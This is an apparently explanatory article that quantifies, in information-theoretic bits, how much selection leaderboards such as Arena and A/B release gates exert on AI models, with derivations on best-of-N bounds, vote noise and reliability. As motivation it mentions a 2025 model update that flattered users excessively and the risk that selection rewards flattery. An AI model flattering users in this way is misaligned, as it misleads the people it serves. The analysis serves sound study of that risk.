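# How many bits of selection leaderboards and A/B rollouts apply to AI models

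## What is being measured: choosing between finished versions of a model

AI developers rarely come out of training with a single model. They usually have several versions of nearly the same system, show some of them to voters or users, and release the one that does best. That is selection, in the sense in which a breeder selects by keeping one puppy from a litter, and information theory has a unit for its strength: the bit, which stands for one halving of the possibilities. How many bits do these choices apply to AI models? At most a few bits per release and probably tens of bits in a year, whereas the rewards in one large run of reinforcement learning fine-tuning can carry up to millions. (Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is the stage of training in which a grader scores a model's attempts and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, toward whatever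 scored well.)

The number of bits matters because selection after training can favour behaviour that nobody trained for. A developer may train a model to be accurate and then unintentionally keep the version that flatters users most, because users vote for it or come back to it more often. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that agreed with users to an absurd degree, and OpenAI later wrote that users in small trials had seemed to like it. If such choices select strongly, they could build up habits over many releases that aren't part of any training objective; if not, the concern is mostly with training itself.

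### The leaderboard and the A/B test

A variant is a candidate version of a model that a developer compares with others before release. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a team near the end of development typically has several variants that differ in their post-training recipe or settings. Each is better at some tasks, but all are about equally good overall. The source distribution is the spread of variants that the developer's training process would produce if nobody chose among them. The developer can only choose a variant from that spread.

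The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, which university researchers launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the site asks for a comparison instead of a grade because it is hard to hold many people to one grading standard, while anyone can pick the better of two answers. By 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

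Developers can also enter models they have not released, and the selection happens among these. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an unreleased model runs under an anonymous label until its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Arena then shares the result privately with the developer and takes the model down. One developer may test several variants this way. Arena states in its *FAQ* that companies try many variations to find the best one, and that votes can influence "which models move forward". Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Arena also sells an evaluation service to model developers and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the service's annualised revenue at $100 million after eight months.

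In an A/B test, the developer of a product such as ChatGPT gives a random share of users the new variant, leaves the rest on the current model, and compares how the two groups behave. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the variant. If that difference is in the right direction, the developer gives everyone the new version. Companies seldom publish what they measure. They may use thumbs-up ratings, but they more likely track how many users return and how much they use the product, since both are easy to log and closely tied to revenue. OpenAI evidently values A/B testing, since in September 2025 it bought Statsig, which makes software for it, and made Statsig's founder its chief technology officer for applications.

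A leaderboard lets a developer pick one variant out of many. An A/B test more often works as a release gate, a pass-or-fail comparison of one variant with the model now in use. Sometimes the two have the same weights and differ only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Such a variant is treated like any other when counting bits.

### From votes to a score

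Two private variants are never paired on Arena, because the policy requires at least one publicly available model in every battle. A developer therefore has to compare its private variants by their results against other models. Plain win rates would mislead here because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a win over a weak opponent counts as much as a win over a strong one.

Arena's answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces to Zermelo in 1929 and to its rediscovery by Bradley and Terry in 1952. The model gives every contestant a single number for its strength and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. Written for two Arena scores, R_A and R_B, the formula is:

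P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A program finds the scores by searching for the set of numbers that would have made the votes people actually cast most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena originally used Elo ratings, the chess system, which shift a little after every game and so count recent games more heavily. That suits players who improve, but a model with fixed weights does not, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that ran the site at the time, gave this as a reason for fitting all the votes at once. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every score would change no prediction.

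*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the text leaderboard for 16 to 22 November 2026, with 1527 points, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 22nd, with 1488. With a gap of 39 points, voters should prefer the top model to the 22nd about 56 times in 100, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556. Between first and second place, 7 points apart, the figure is 51 in 100. A gap of 100 points raises it to 64%, and a gap of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

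*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses e instead of 10 in the formula above, which changes the result for a 400-point gap from 91% to 73%. The leaderboard's own error margins fit base 10 better. The September edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists a model with 27,189 votes and a margin of ±5 points. With that many votes, a 95% margin should be about ±4 points using base 10 and about ±9.5 using e.

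Giving each model a single number is a strong simplification. If voters prefer A to B and B to C, the fit implies that they prefer A to C, although people might like A for poetry and C for code. Votes are also biased by things unrelated to the answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two such biases that turned up in May 2026, in votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into battles. Those votes favored the model on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the one that had been answering earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. The score is still the best public measure of what voters prefer, and a developer choosing between variants would act on it.

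### Bits, entropy and KL divergence

Suppose a developer has 8 variants and, before any votes come in, each is equally likely to be released. Picking one takes three halvings, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, so it is 3 bits of selection. Picking one of N variants is at most log2 N bits. Using a logarithm makes the bits from independent choices add up. For example, two separate choices among 8 single out one of 64 combinations, which is 6 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms and count in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 3 bits are about 2.08 nats.

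Entropy extends the count to possibilities that are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits needed to settle what happens:

H = −Σ p log2 p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each. Eight equally likely variants again give 3 bits. A release gate that passes half of the variants it tests gives 1 bit. A gate that passes nine in ten gives only 0.47 bits, because the outcome was mostly predictable before the test.

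KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log2(P / Q)

If Q gives each of the 8 variants a probability of 1/8 and P puts all the probability on one of them, the divergence is log2 8, or 3 bits. Now suppose the votes are so noisy that the best variant wins only half the time, and the other seven share the remaining half equally, at 1/14 each. The divergence from Q is then 0.5 × log2(4) + 0.5 × log2(8/14), or about 0.6 bits.

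In that example, the votes choose one of 8 variants to release, which takes 3 bits. Only 0.6 of those bits depend on which variant is best, and the remaining 2.4 are luck. If every voter flipped a coin, the developer would still release one variant out of 8 but would not have selected for any trait. The 3 bits are therefore an upper limit on how strongly the choice can favour quality, flattery or anything else that moves votes, and noise keeps the actual selection below that limit.

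### One yardstick for choosing and for training

Picking a variant can take a manager one look at a table of scores, whereas training by reward adjusts billions of weights thousands of times. The natural way to compare them is by how much information the feedback (votes, usage figures or rewards) contributes to the choice of the deployed weights.

An observer could know a developer's training data, code, random seeds and everything else about the process except the feedback. They still couldn't say exactly which weights will end up in the product, because that depends on votes or rewards still to come. Learning the feedback removes this uncertainty. The measure is the entropy removed, which information theorists call the mutual information between the feedback and the weights. It is also a KL divergence, the distance between what the observer expects after seeing the feedback and what they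 expected before, averaged over all the feedback that might have arrived.

Choosing a variant applies only a few bits of selection, however much feedback there is. Even if all 82 million votes in Arena's history informed a choice among 8 variants, the shipped weights would reflect at most 3 bits of information from them, because the votes can change only which of the 8 existing files the developer deploys. Everything else about those weights came from training. Extra votes do reduce the part of the selection that is due to luck, but it takes many of them, because one vote between two models 39 points apart gives only about 0.009 bits of information about which is stronger.

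Training by reward can put far more information from feedback into a model than choosing between finished versions can. Each reward can alter the weights, and the altered model then makes the next attempts, which earn new rewards. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so a run with a million of them puts at most a million bits into the weights. The true figure is lower, possibly much lower. A task that the model already passes nine times in ten yields 0.47 bits per attempt, the same as the lenient release gate, and the algorithm may not keep all the information in the rewards. Still, the counts for both methods are upper limits on the same quantity, so it is fair to compare them.

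Bits count how many times selection halves the set of options, but they don't measure how different the options are. A choice between two variants applies at most one bit of selection, whether they differ in a few turns of phrase or one is blunt and the other sycophantic. A developer whose variants differ widely can therefore change a model's behavior a lot with a single bit.

Feedback from one leaderboard can also reach the weights through both selection and training. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares conversation data with the developer, who may train on it. Singh and colleagues tried this with a fixed training budget, and raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Information that reaches the weights this way counts as training, not selection, even though it comes from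 the same visitors to the same site.

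## The ceiling: the best of N is worth at most log2 N bits

Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants from Meta in one month. If a developer could measure each of 27 variants without noise, the best would always win. Two reasonable ways to calculate the strength of this selection give 4.8 bits and 3.4 bits.

The 4.8 bits are log2 27, the information needed to identify which of the 27 files won for an observer who already knows everything about the process except the votes.

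An observer who doesn't know the random seeds knows only the source distribution, not the list of files. If the developer released a variant at random, this observer would expect a typical draw from that distribution. If the observer knows that the developer releases the best of 27, they expect something near the top. The KL divergence between those two expectations is 3.4 bits. We call this the shift, and it measures how far the choice moves the released model from what training alone would have produced.

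### Deriving the shift

Give every possible variant a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the source distribution that scores below it. A variant drawn at random is equally likely to have any rank, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N draws do, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, N u^(N−1). The shift is the KL divergence of that density from the flat one:

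shift = ∫ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du, for u from 0 to 1

= ln N + (N−1) ∫ N u^(N−1) ln u du

= ln N − (N−1)/N nats

The last step follows because the remaining integral equals −1/N. The shape of the score distribution doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only ranks. Multiplying by 1.44 converts the result to bits.

| Variants (N) | Naming the winner: log2 N | Shift from the source distribution |
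| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 27 | 4.8 bits | 3.4 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 5.2 bits |
| 5,200 | 12.3 bits | 10.9 bits |

(5,200 is 100 variants a week for a year, all entered in a single contest.)

The two columns never differ by more than 1.44 bits, which is 1 nat. The shift falls short of log2 N because the winner doesn't always come from the top 1/N of the source distribution. With 27 variants, there is a 36% chance that none of them is in the top 1/27, since (26/27)^27 ≈ 0.36, and the developer then releases a less exceptional model. The loss is proportionally much larger with two variants. A quarter of the time both come from the bottom half, so even the better one is below the median. The winner's distribution is therefore only 0.3 bits away from that of a random draw, although identifying the winner takes a full bit.

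The bit count to compare with training rewards is log2 N, but the shift is more useful for judging how unusual the released model is likely to be.

### When the shift is smaller than the formula

The formula for the shift comes from work on another use of best-of-N, in which a language model writes several responses to one prompt and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. The same mathematics applies to selecting whole models. Papers in that field had treated ln N − (N−1)/N as the exact divergence since at least 2020. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower.

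Their counterexample has just two possible outputs, equally likely, one better than the other. Suppose, equivalently, that half of a developer's variants flatter users, and that voters favor flattery and care about nothing else. The best of N flatters unless none of the N variants do, so it flatters with probability 1 − 1/2^N. The shift is then 1 bit minus the entropy of whether the winner flatters. For 2 variants it is 0.19 bits, for 5 it is 0.80, and for 27 it is just under 1, where the formula gives 3.4. It never exceeds 1 bit, however large N grows, because selection can at most make flattery certain, which rules out only half of the variants.

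The proof assigns each possible outcome its own interval of ranks. Within an interval, the winner's density N u^(N−1) rises with u, but every rank there stands for the same outcome, so only the average density matters. Replacing a varying density with its average can only lower the divergence. If every outcome is rare, the intervals are narrow and the divergence falls only slightly. Beirami and colleagues showed that when no outcome has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ nats. For 27 variants and a δ of one in a million, that is about 0.001 nats.

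Two sets of trained weights are almost never identical, but the formula is nearly exact for models only when the scores also separate them finely. If voters respond to a hundred small differences in tone, accuracy and formatting, nearly every variant has its own score and the formula holds. If they respond mainly to one trait that a variant either has or lacks, the two-outcome case is closer to the truth.

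Beirami and colleagues also computed the shift for a case with five outcomes, in which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. As N grows, the shift soon levels off at about 2 bits, because the developer reliably gets the best of the four common outcomes and almost never sees the rare one. The shift starts to rise again only as N approaches 10,000. A developer can't select a trait that none of its variants has, even if voters would like it.

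*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof that also covers ties, where different outputs earn the same score. The proof uses the data processing inequality, the rule that putting two distributions through the same procedure can't move them further apart. This rule holds for many measures of distance besides KL divergence, so the proof gives a bound for each, and two of these bounds have concrete implications for behaviour.

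One is the total variation distance, the largest difference that selection can make to the probability of any yes-or-no trait. Mroueh's bound is 25 percentage points for 2 variants, 53 for 5 and 85 for 27. So if half of all variants would flatter users, choosing between two can raise the chance of releasing one that does to at most 75%.

The other is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter that sets how much weight falls on the outcomes whose probability grew most. KL divergence is one member of the family. When the parameter is infinite, only the largest growth counts, and the bound is exactly log2 N. This means that choosing among N variants can make any trait at most N times as likely as it was in the source distribution. The released variant can have a trait only if at least one of the N has it, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance for a single variant.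 If a developer chooses among 27 variants, a quirk that appears in one variant in 1,000 will therefore reach users at most 2.7% of the time, even if voters strongly prefer it.

The corrected reading of the formula is now standard enough that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as an upper bound in a proof about how best-of-N relates to reinforcement learning.

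### From bits to gain

How much better the winner is also depends on how widely the variants differ, which the standard deviation σ of their true quality measures. If true quality follows a normal distribution, the average gain over a typical variant is σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws:

E_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The integral has no simple general solution, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its value for every N up to 200. For N = 5,200, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)^4, which works from 2 draws to 100 million.

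| Variants (N) | Expected gain | Limit from the shift | √(2 ln N) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 σ | 0.62 σ | 1.18 σ |
| 5 | 1.16 σ | 1.27 σ | 1.79 σ |
| 27 | 2.00 σ | 2.16 σ | 2.57 σ |
| 100 | 2.51 σ | 2.69 σ | 3.03 σ |
| 5,200 | 3.7 σ | 3.89 σ | 4.14 σ |

The third column comes from a theorem in Mroueh that connects bits with gain. If the source distribution has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method of selection or training can raise the average score by more than σ √(2 × shift), with the shift in nats. Best-of-N gets within about 10% of that limit in every row. Because of the square root, the first bits raise the limit the most, and doubling it takes four times the shift.

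Suppose the true scores of a developer's variants have a standard deviation of 10 Arena points. On average, the best of 27 variants would then score 20 points above the mean, and voters would prefer it to a variant with the mean score about 53 times in 100. Testing 100 variants instead of 27 would add 5 points and raise that rate to about 54 in 100.

The last column is the usual rule of thumb for large N. It shows the diminishing returns clearly, but it is a poor estimate of the gain at any N a developer is likely to reach. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compared it with exact values and found it about a quarter too high at N = 50 and still 6% too high at N = 1 billion. They recommended dropping it unless N is "fantastically large". Their replacement is the score that a fraction 0.56/N of the distribution exceeds, which gives 2.28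 at N = 50 against a true value of 2.25. Returns still diminish quickly, since doubling the gain from 5 variants takes 61 variants, and doubling the gain from 27 takes roughly 18,000.

All of this assumes a normal distribution. If a training process occasionally produces a variant far better than the rest, the upper tail is heavier and selection can gain more. Mroueh shows that for one such class of distributions the limit has an extra term proportional to the shift, so later bits lose less of their value. This seems unlikely to matter much for overall quality near the end of development, since Singh and colleagues describe the variants at that stage as about equally good. It could matter more for a single trait such as flattery, since a small change in a training recipe might affect one habit a lot.

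The best of N draws is better than a fresh draw from the source distribution with probability N/(N+1), or 96% for N = 27, because each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. Beirami and colleagues proved that this too is an upper bound, since ties can make the probability lower. The probability refers to true quality rather than votes, and a variant that is almost certain to be better can still win only 53 votes in 100.

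### Release gates

A release gate has no fixed N, because a developer whose variant fails can make another. Beirami and colleagues analysed the equivalent procedure for responses, which they call rewind-and-repeat, where responses are drawn until one clears a threshold.

If one variant in five passes and only passing variants are released, each passing variant is five times as likely to be released as it would be under a random draw from the source distribution. The shift is therefore log2 5, or about 2.3 bits. For any pass rate p, the shift is exactly log2(1/p) bits.

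The average information per decision is much lower. A pass carries 2.32 bits but happens only a fifth of the time, and a failure carries 0.32 bits, so the average is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. The 0.72-bit average is the figure to use when adding up all the tests a developer runs in a year, while the 2.32 bits apply to a single variant that passed.

The two figures are consistent. A developer needs five tests on average to get a pass, and five decisions at 0.72 bits each make 3.6 bits. Of those, 2.3 bits affect how good the released variant is. The other 1.3 only specify how many variants failed before it, which makes no difference to the user. The gap between log2 N and the shift of a best-of-N winner arises in the same way, because some of the information that identifies the winner is only its position in the batch.

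A gate that one in five variants passes selects more strongly than picking the best of five. With perfect measurement and normally distributed quality, a variant that passes the gate is on average 1.40 σ better than a typical one, compared with 1.16 σ for the best of five. Every variant that passes the gate is in the top fifth, while the best of five is in the top fifth only 67% of the time. However, the gate takes an unpredictable number of attempts, and about one time in ten the developer has to test more than ten variants to find one that passes.

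Per bit, though, best-of-N gains more than a gate. A best-of-N choice with the same 2.3-bit shift needs 12 or 13 variants and gains about 1.65 σ. The gate gains less because a variant that barely passes is as likely to ship as an outstanding one. Beirami and colleagues found the same ordering when they compared the two methods by win rate.

Most real gates compare the new variant with the model now in use, so the pass rate depends on how good that model is. If it is a typical draw from the same distribution as the new variants, half of them would beat it under perfect measurement, and a pass is worth 1 bit. If it is the best of 27 draws from that distribution, 1 new variant in 28 would beat it on average, so passes are rare but worth several bits each. Developers also improve their training between releases, which raises the pass rate and makes each pass less selective.

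### Keeping several variants

A developer may also use a leaderboard to make a shortlist, say the top 3 of 27 models. There are 2,925 possible shortlists of that size, so naming one takes log2 2,925, or 11.5 bits. Those bits describe the three models together, not any one of them. If the developer releases one of the three at random, the selection can make a trait at most 27/3 = 9 times as likely as in the source distribution, so the ceiling for the released model is log2 9, or 3.2 bits. The average gain is 1.62 σ, compared with 2.00 σ for releasing the top model. For a random pick from the best k of N, the ceiling is log2(N/k).

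If an A/B test then picks the best of the three, it adds at most log2 3, or 1.6 bits. The total is at most 4.8 bits, the same as for choosing one of 27 in a single step. Splitting a choice into stages can make it cheaper, for example by running the expensive test on only a few finalists, but it doesn't increase the maximum number of bits.

### Similar variants

So far we have assumed that the variants are independent draws from the source distribution. Real variants often start from the same pretrained model, so they share most of what determines their quality, and choosing among them can't change what they share.

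A simple model splits each variant's true quality into a part that the whole batch shares and a part of its own. Let ρ be the correlation between any two variants, which is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no effect on which variant wins and adds nothing to the gain on average. Only the individual parts are left to select on, and their standard deviation is σ √(1−ρ). The expected gain is therefore

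gain = √(1−ρ) × σ × E_N

This is a special case of a result in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962), which shows how to get the moments of every ranked value, not just the maximum, from the independent case.

With 27 variants, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the gain from 2.00 σ to 1.41 σ, about what 8 independent variants would give. At 0.9 the gain is 0.63 σ, barely more than the best of 2 independent variants would give, and at 0.99 it is 0.20 σ. The developer still picks one of 27 variants in each case, so the count stays at 4.8 bits, but each bit yields a smaller gain.

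The factor √(1−ρ) is needed if σ describes all the models that the developer's process might produce, including those from other pretraining runs. If σ is the spread within one batch, it already leaves out whatever the batch shares, so the gain is σ × E_N, and including the factor would apply the correction twice. An estimate based on the scores of one developer's private variants would use the within-batch spread.

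A developer who deliberately makes the variants unlike each other gains only slightly more if σ stays the same. When every pair of N variants has the same correlation, that correlation can't fall below −1/(N−1), and for 27 variants this minimum raises the gain by 2%. More generally, Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that σ √(2 ln N) caps the expected maximum of N normal variables whether or not they are independent. Variety helps mainly by increasing σ, for example when the developer tries different training recipes instead of rerunning one recipe with new random seeds.

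In the extreme case, some variants are near-copies of each other. Suppose the 27 variants are 9 different models in 3 almost identical copies each. Voters can separate the 9 models but not the copies, so at most log2 9, or 3.2 of the 4.8 bits, can reflect quality, and the other 1.6 come from chance. The gain is the same as from choosing among 9 variants, 1.49 σ, where σ is now the spread among the 9 models. The same limit applies to any single trait. If all 27 variants inherit the same tendency to flatter from the model they started from, choosing among them applies no selection to flattery, even if voters care about it more than any other trait.

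## How noisy votes reduce the bits on a leaderboard

The ceiling of log2 N bits assumes that the best variant always wins. On a real leaderboard, each score comes from a limited number of votes by people who often disagree, so the choice of winner depends partly on luck. A variant's true quality is the score it would get with unlimited votes. If a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, the leaderboard probably applies between 0.5 and 2 bits of selection to true quality, depending mostly on how much the variants differ in it.

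### What one vote is worth

Suppose two models are 40 Arena points apart, and an observer knows the size of the gap but not which model is ahead. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the better model a probability p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.557 of winning a vote. Before the vote, the observer is missing exactly 1 bit. If A wins, they believe with probability 0.557 that A is better, so they are still missing the entropy of a 56–44 split. The difference is what the vote contributed:

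information per vote = 1 + p log2 p + (1−p) log2(1−p)

At a gap of 40 rating points, a vote carries 0.0095 bits. At 10 points, the better model wins a vote with a probability of only 0.514, and the vote carries 0.0006 bits. The information falls with the square of the gap, so a quarter of the gap gives a sixteenth of the information. Choosing the model with the most votes has a 95% chance of identifying the better one after about 200 votes at 40 points, and after about 3,300 votes at 10 points.

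These figures are for votes with a winner. A tie gives no information about which model is better. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, voters called a tie 35% of the time between unrelated models and 44% of the time between two versions of one model. With 35% ties, a vote between models 40 points apart carries 0.006 bits on average.

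When voters do pick a winner between two versions of one model, though, they agree with each other more often than the scores predict. The Arena scores of yi-large-preview and yi-large imply that the preview should win 55% of the time, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that votes between versions are as one-sided as Bradley-Terry would predict if the score gap were 37% larger (with a 95% interval of 20% to 76%). Their explanation is that near-copies are alike in most ways, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, whereas choosing between two unlike models is more a matter of taste.

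With both the extra ties and the extra decisiveness counted, a vote between two versions of a model 40 points apart carries about 0.010 bits, 1.6 times as much as a vote between unrelated models with the same gap. Arena never pairs two private variants, so developers would have to run their own head-to-head tests to get this extra information.

### The standard error of a score

What a developer gets from Arena is a score for each variant, and the standard error of that score is the typical size of its random error. Suppose a variant wins a share p of its n votes. The standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in the log-odds of winning (the natural logarithm of p/(1−p)) changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so dividing by p(1−p) gives the standard error of the log-odds, 1/√(n p(1−p)). In an even match p is one half, and this becomes 2/√n. One unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10,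 or about 174 Arena points. Therefore

standard error ≈ 347 / √n points

The error is 11 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's policy for unreleased models, and 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. Halving the error takes four times as many votes.

The formula assumes even matches, opponents whose scores are known exactly, and no ties. Uneven matches matter little, because a variant that wins 75% of its votes has a standard error only 15% larger than in even matches, and Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Arena concentrates votes on pairs of similar strength. Errors in the opponents' scores also matter little as long as all the variants face roughly the same opponents, because they then shift all the variants' scores together.

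Arena counts a tie as half a win, which is always close to the average result, so ties make scores less noisy. With 35% ties, the standard error at 3,000 votes is 5.1 points instead of 6.3. But ties also shrink the gaps between models' true scores by about 35%, which outweighs the reduction in noise. For telling variants apart, 3,000 votes with 35% ties are about as useful as 1,950 votes without ties.

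Real votes are also noisier than the formula assumes. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of the results was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce in the older data and 1.13 times in a 2025 release. This would raise the standard error by 31% and 6%, respectively. But the errors in the formula seem to roughly cancel, since the leaderboard's ±5 margin for its model with 27,189 votes is close to the predicted ±4.

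### Reliability and the true gain

Whether an error of 6.3 points is large depends on how far apart the variants are. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true quality:

reliability = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality within the batch and s is the standard error of a score. Developers don't publish σ for their private variants, so the two values used here are examples. Both assume 3,000 votes per variant, which makes s² about 40. If σ is 10 points, reliability is 100 / (100 + 40) ≈ 0.71. If σ is 3 points, reliability is 9 / (9 + 40) ≈ 0.18, and more than four fifths of the variance in the scores is noise.

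The expected gain follows in two steps if both quality and noise have normal distributions. First, noise makes the measured scores more spread out than the true ones, with a standard deviation of σ/√reliability. The winner's measured score is therefore above the mean by E_N × σ/√reliability on average, where E_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Second, only part of that lead is real. The best estimate of any variant's true lead over the mean is its measured lead multiplied by the reliability. Multiplying the two gives

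true gain = √reliability × σ × E_N

(The measured lead is larger than the true one, which is the winner's curse.)

E_N is 2.00 for 27 variants. With a spread of 10 points, the winner is on average 17 points better than a typical variant, compared with 20 under perfect measurement. With a spread of 3 points, it is 2.6 points better instead of 6. The gain is proportional to the square root of the reliability, so with the 3-point spread the developer keeps 43% of the possible gain even though the reliability is only 0.18.

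Choosing the variant with the top score can be useful even when none of the comparisons behind the choice is statistically significant. At 3,000 votes each, the difference between two variants has a 95% margin of about ±18 points. If σ is 10, two randomly chosen variants differ by 11 points on average, so most pairs would fail a significance test. The developer still gains 17 points on average by releasing the top-scoring variant. Significance matters for claiming that one model is better than another, but a developer who has to release something does best by taking the highest score, however uncertain it is.

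### How many bits reach true quality

The useful part of the selection is the shift in true quality rather than measured score, and that shift has an upper and a lower bound.

The upper bound comes from the data processing inequality. The variant with the highest measured score wins, and the same noisy relationship connects measured score to true quality for every variant, including the winner. Selection therefore can't shift true quality by more bits than it shifts measured score, which is 3.4 bits for 27 variants.

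The lower bound is Mroueh's limit on gain read backwards: a given gain requires a minimum number of bits. If quality follows a normal distribution and the average rises by δ standard deviations, the shift is at least δ²/2 nats. Here δ is √reliability × E_N, which gives

shift in true quality ≥ reliability × E_N² / 2 nats

For 27 variants, the right-hand side is 2.9 bits times the reliability. This is 2.1 bits with a spread of 10 points and 0.5 bits with a spread of 3 points.

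| Votes per variant | Reliability (σ = 10) | True gain | Bits, at least | Reliability (σ = 3) | True gain | Bits, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 13 points | 1.3 | 0.07 | 1.6 points | 0.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.71 | 17 points | 2.1 | 0.18 | 2.6 points | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 19 points | 2.6 | 0.43 | 3.9 points | 1.2 |
| 30,000 | 0.96 | 20 points | 2.8 | 0.69 | 5.0 points | 2.0 |

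The true number of bits is much closer to the lower bound than the upper one. The winner's true quality has a nearly normal distribution. In units of σ, its mean is δ, and its variance v is about 0.47 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. The divergence between two normal distributions is then (δ² + v − 1 − ln v)/2 nats, which gives about 2.2 bits in the first case and 0.5 bits in the second. (With perfect measurement, the same approximation gives 3.3 bits, against an exact value of 3.4.) Noise therefore removes about a third of the bits achievable with perfect measurement in the first case and more than four fifths in the second.

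More votes help most when the variants are similar, but a small improvement then takes many votes. Giving 30,000 votes to each of 27 variants takes 810,000 votes, about 1% of all the votes Arena has ever collected. The selected model would be 5 points better than a typical variant, so voters would prefer it to that variant less than 51 times in 100. A developer with similar variants would probably do better to make more varied ones, since tripling σ from 3 to 9 raises the reliability as much as nine times the votes and also triples the quality differences between variants.

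A fixed test has an advantage here because every variant answers the same questions. If the test has unusually easy questions, all the scores rise together and the choice doesn't change. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how much of their random error the variants share. For five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model, the errors in the combined score on two tests had a correlation of 0.46, so only about 54% of the noise variance could affect which version won. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they treated one test's choice of subjects as random, as well as its individual questions. On Arena, different visitors judge each variant on different prompts, so the variants share very little of the noise.

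### How often the top model is the best one

Studies of public rankings confirm that noise often decides first place. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), used data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their accuracy on fixed sets of questions. It treated those questions as a sample from a larger population and drew new samples. The model with the top score was also the best over the whole population only 0–58% of the time. Sets of plausible winners, built to have at least a 95% chance of containing the best model, held 8 to 35 models. A simulation of Chatbot Arena showed similar instability.

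A leaderboard can still apply some selection even if it rarely puts the single best model first. Suppose 8 of a developer's 27 variants are equally good and better than the rest, and the votes always put one of those 8 on top at random. Each of the 8 wins an eighth of the time, but the selection is still worth log2(27/8), or about 1.8 bits. When many models are nearly tied, the best one is unlikely to come first, but missing it makes little difference.

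SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, shows a tie of this kind. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random tasks from it and ranked all 173 entries again. The two entries that shared first place came top in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Their method put 13 entries in a leading group whose order the data couldn't determine. Each draw used only 268 tasks, so small real differences were harder to detect than on the full test, where the ranking may be a little more stable. Of the 14 benchmarks they examined, 12 had more than one model in the leading group.

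Differences further down are just as uncertain. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and in 391 of them the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a rank spread next to each rank, giving the best and worst rank a model could have if the true scores lay anywhere within their margins of error.

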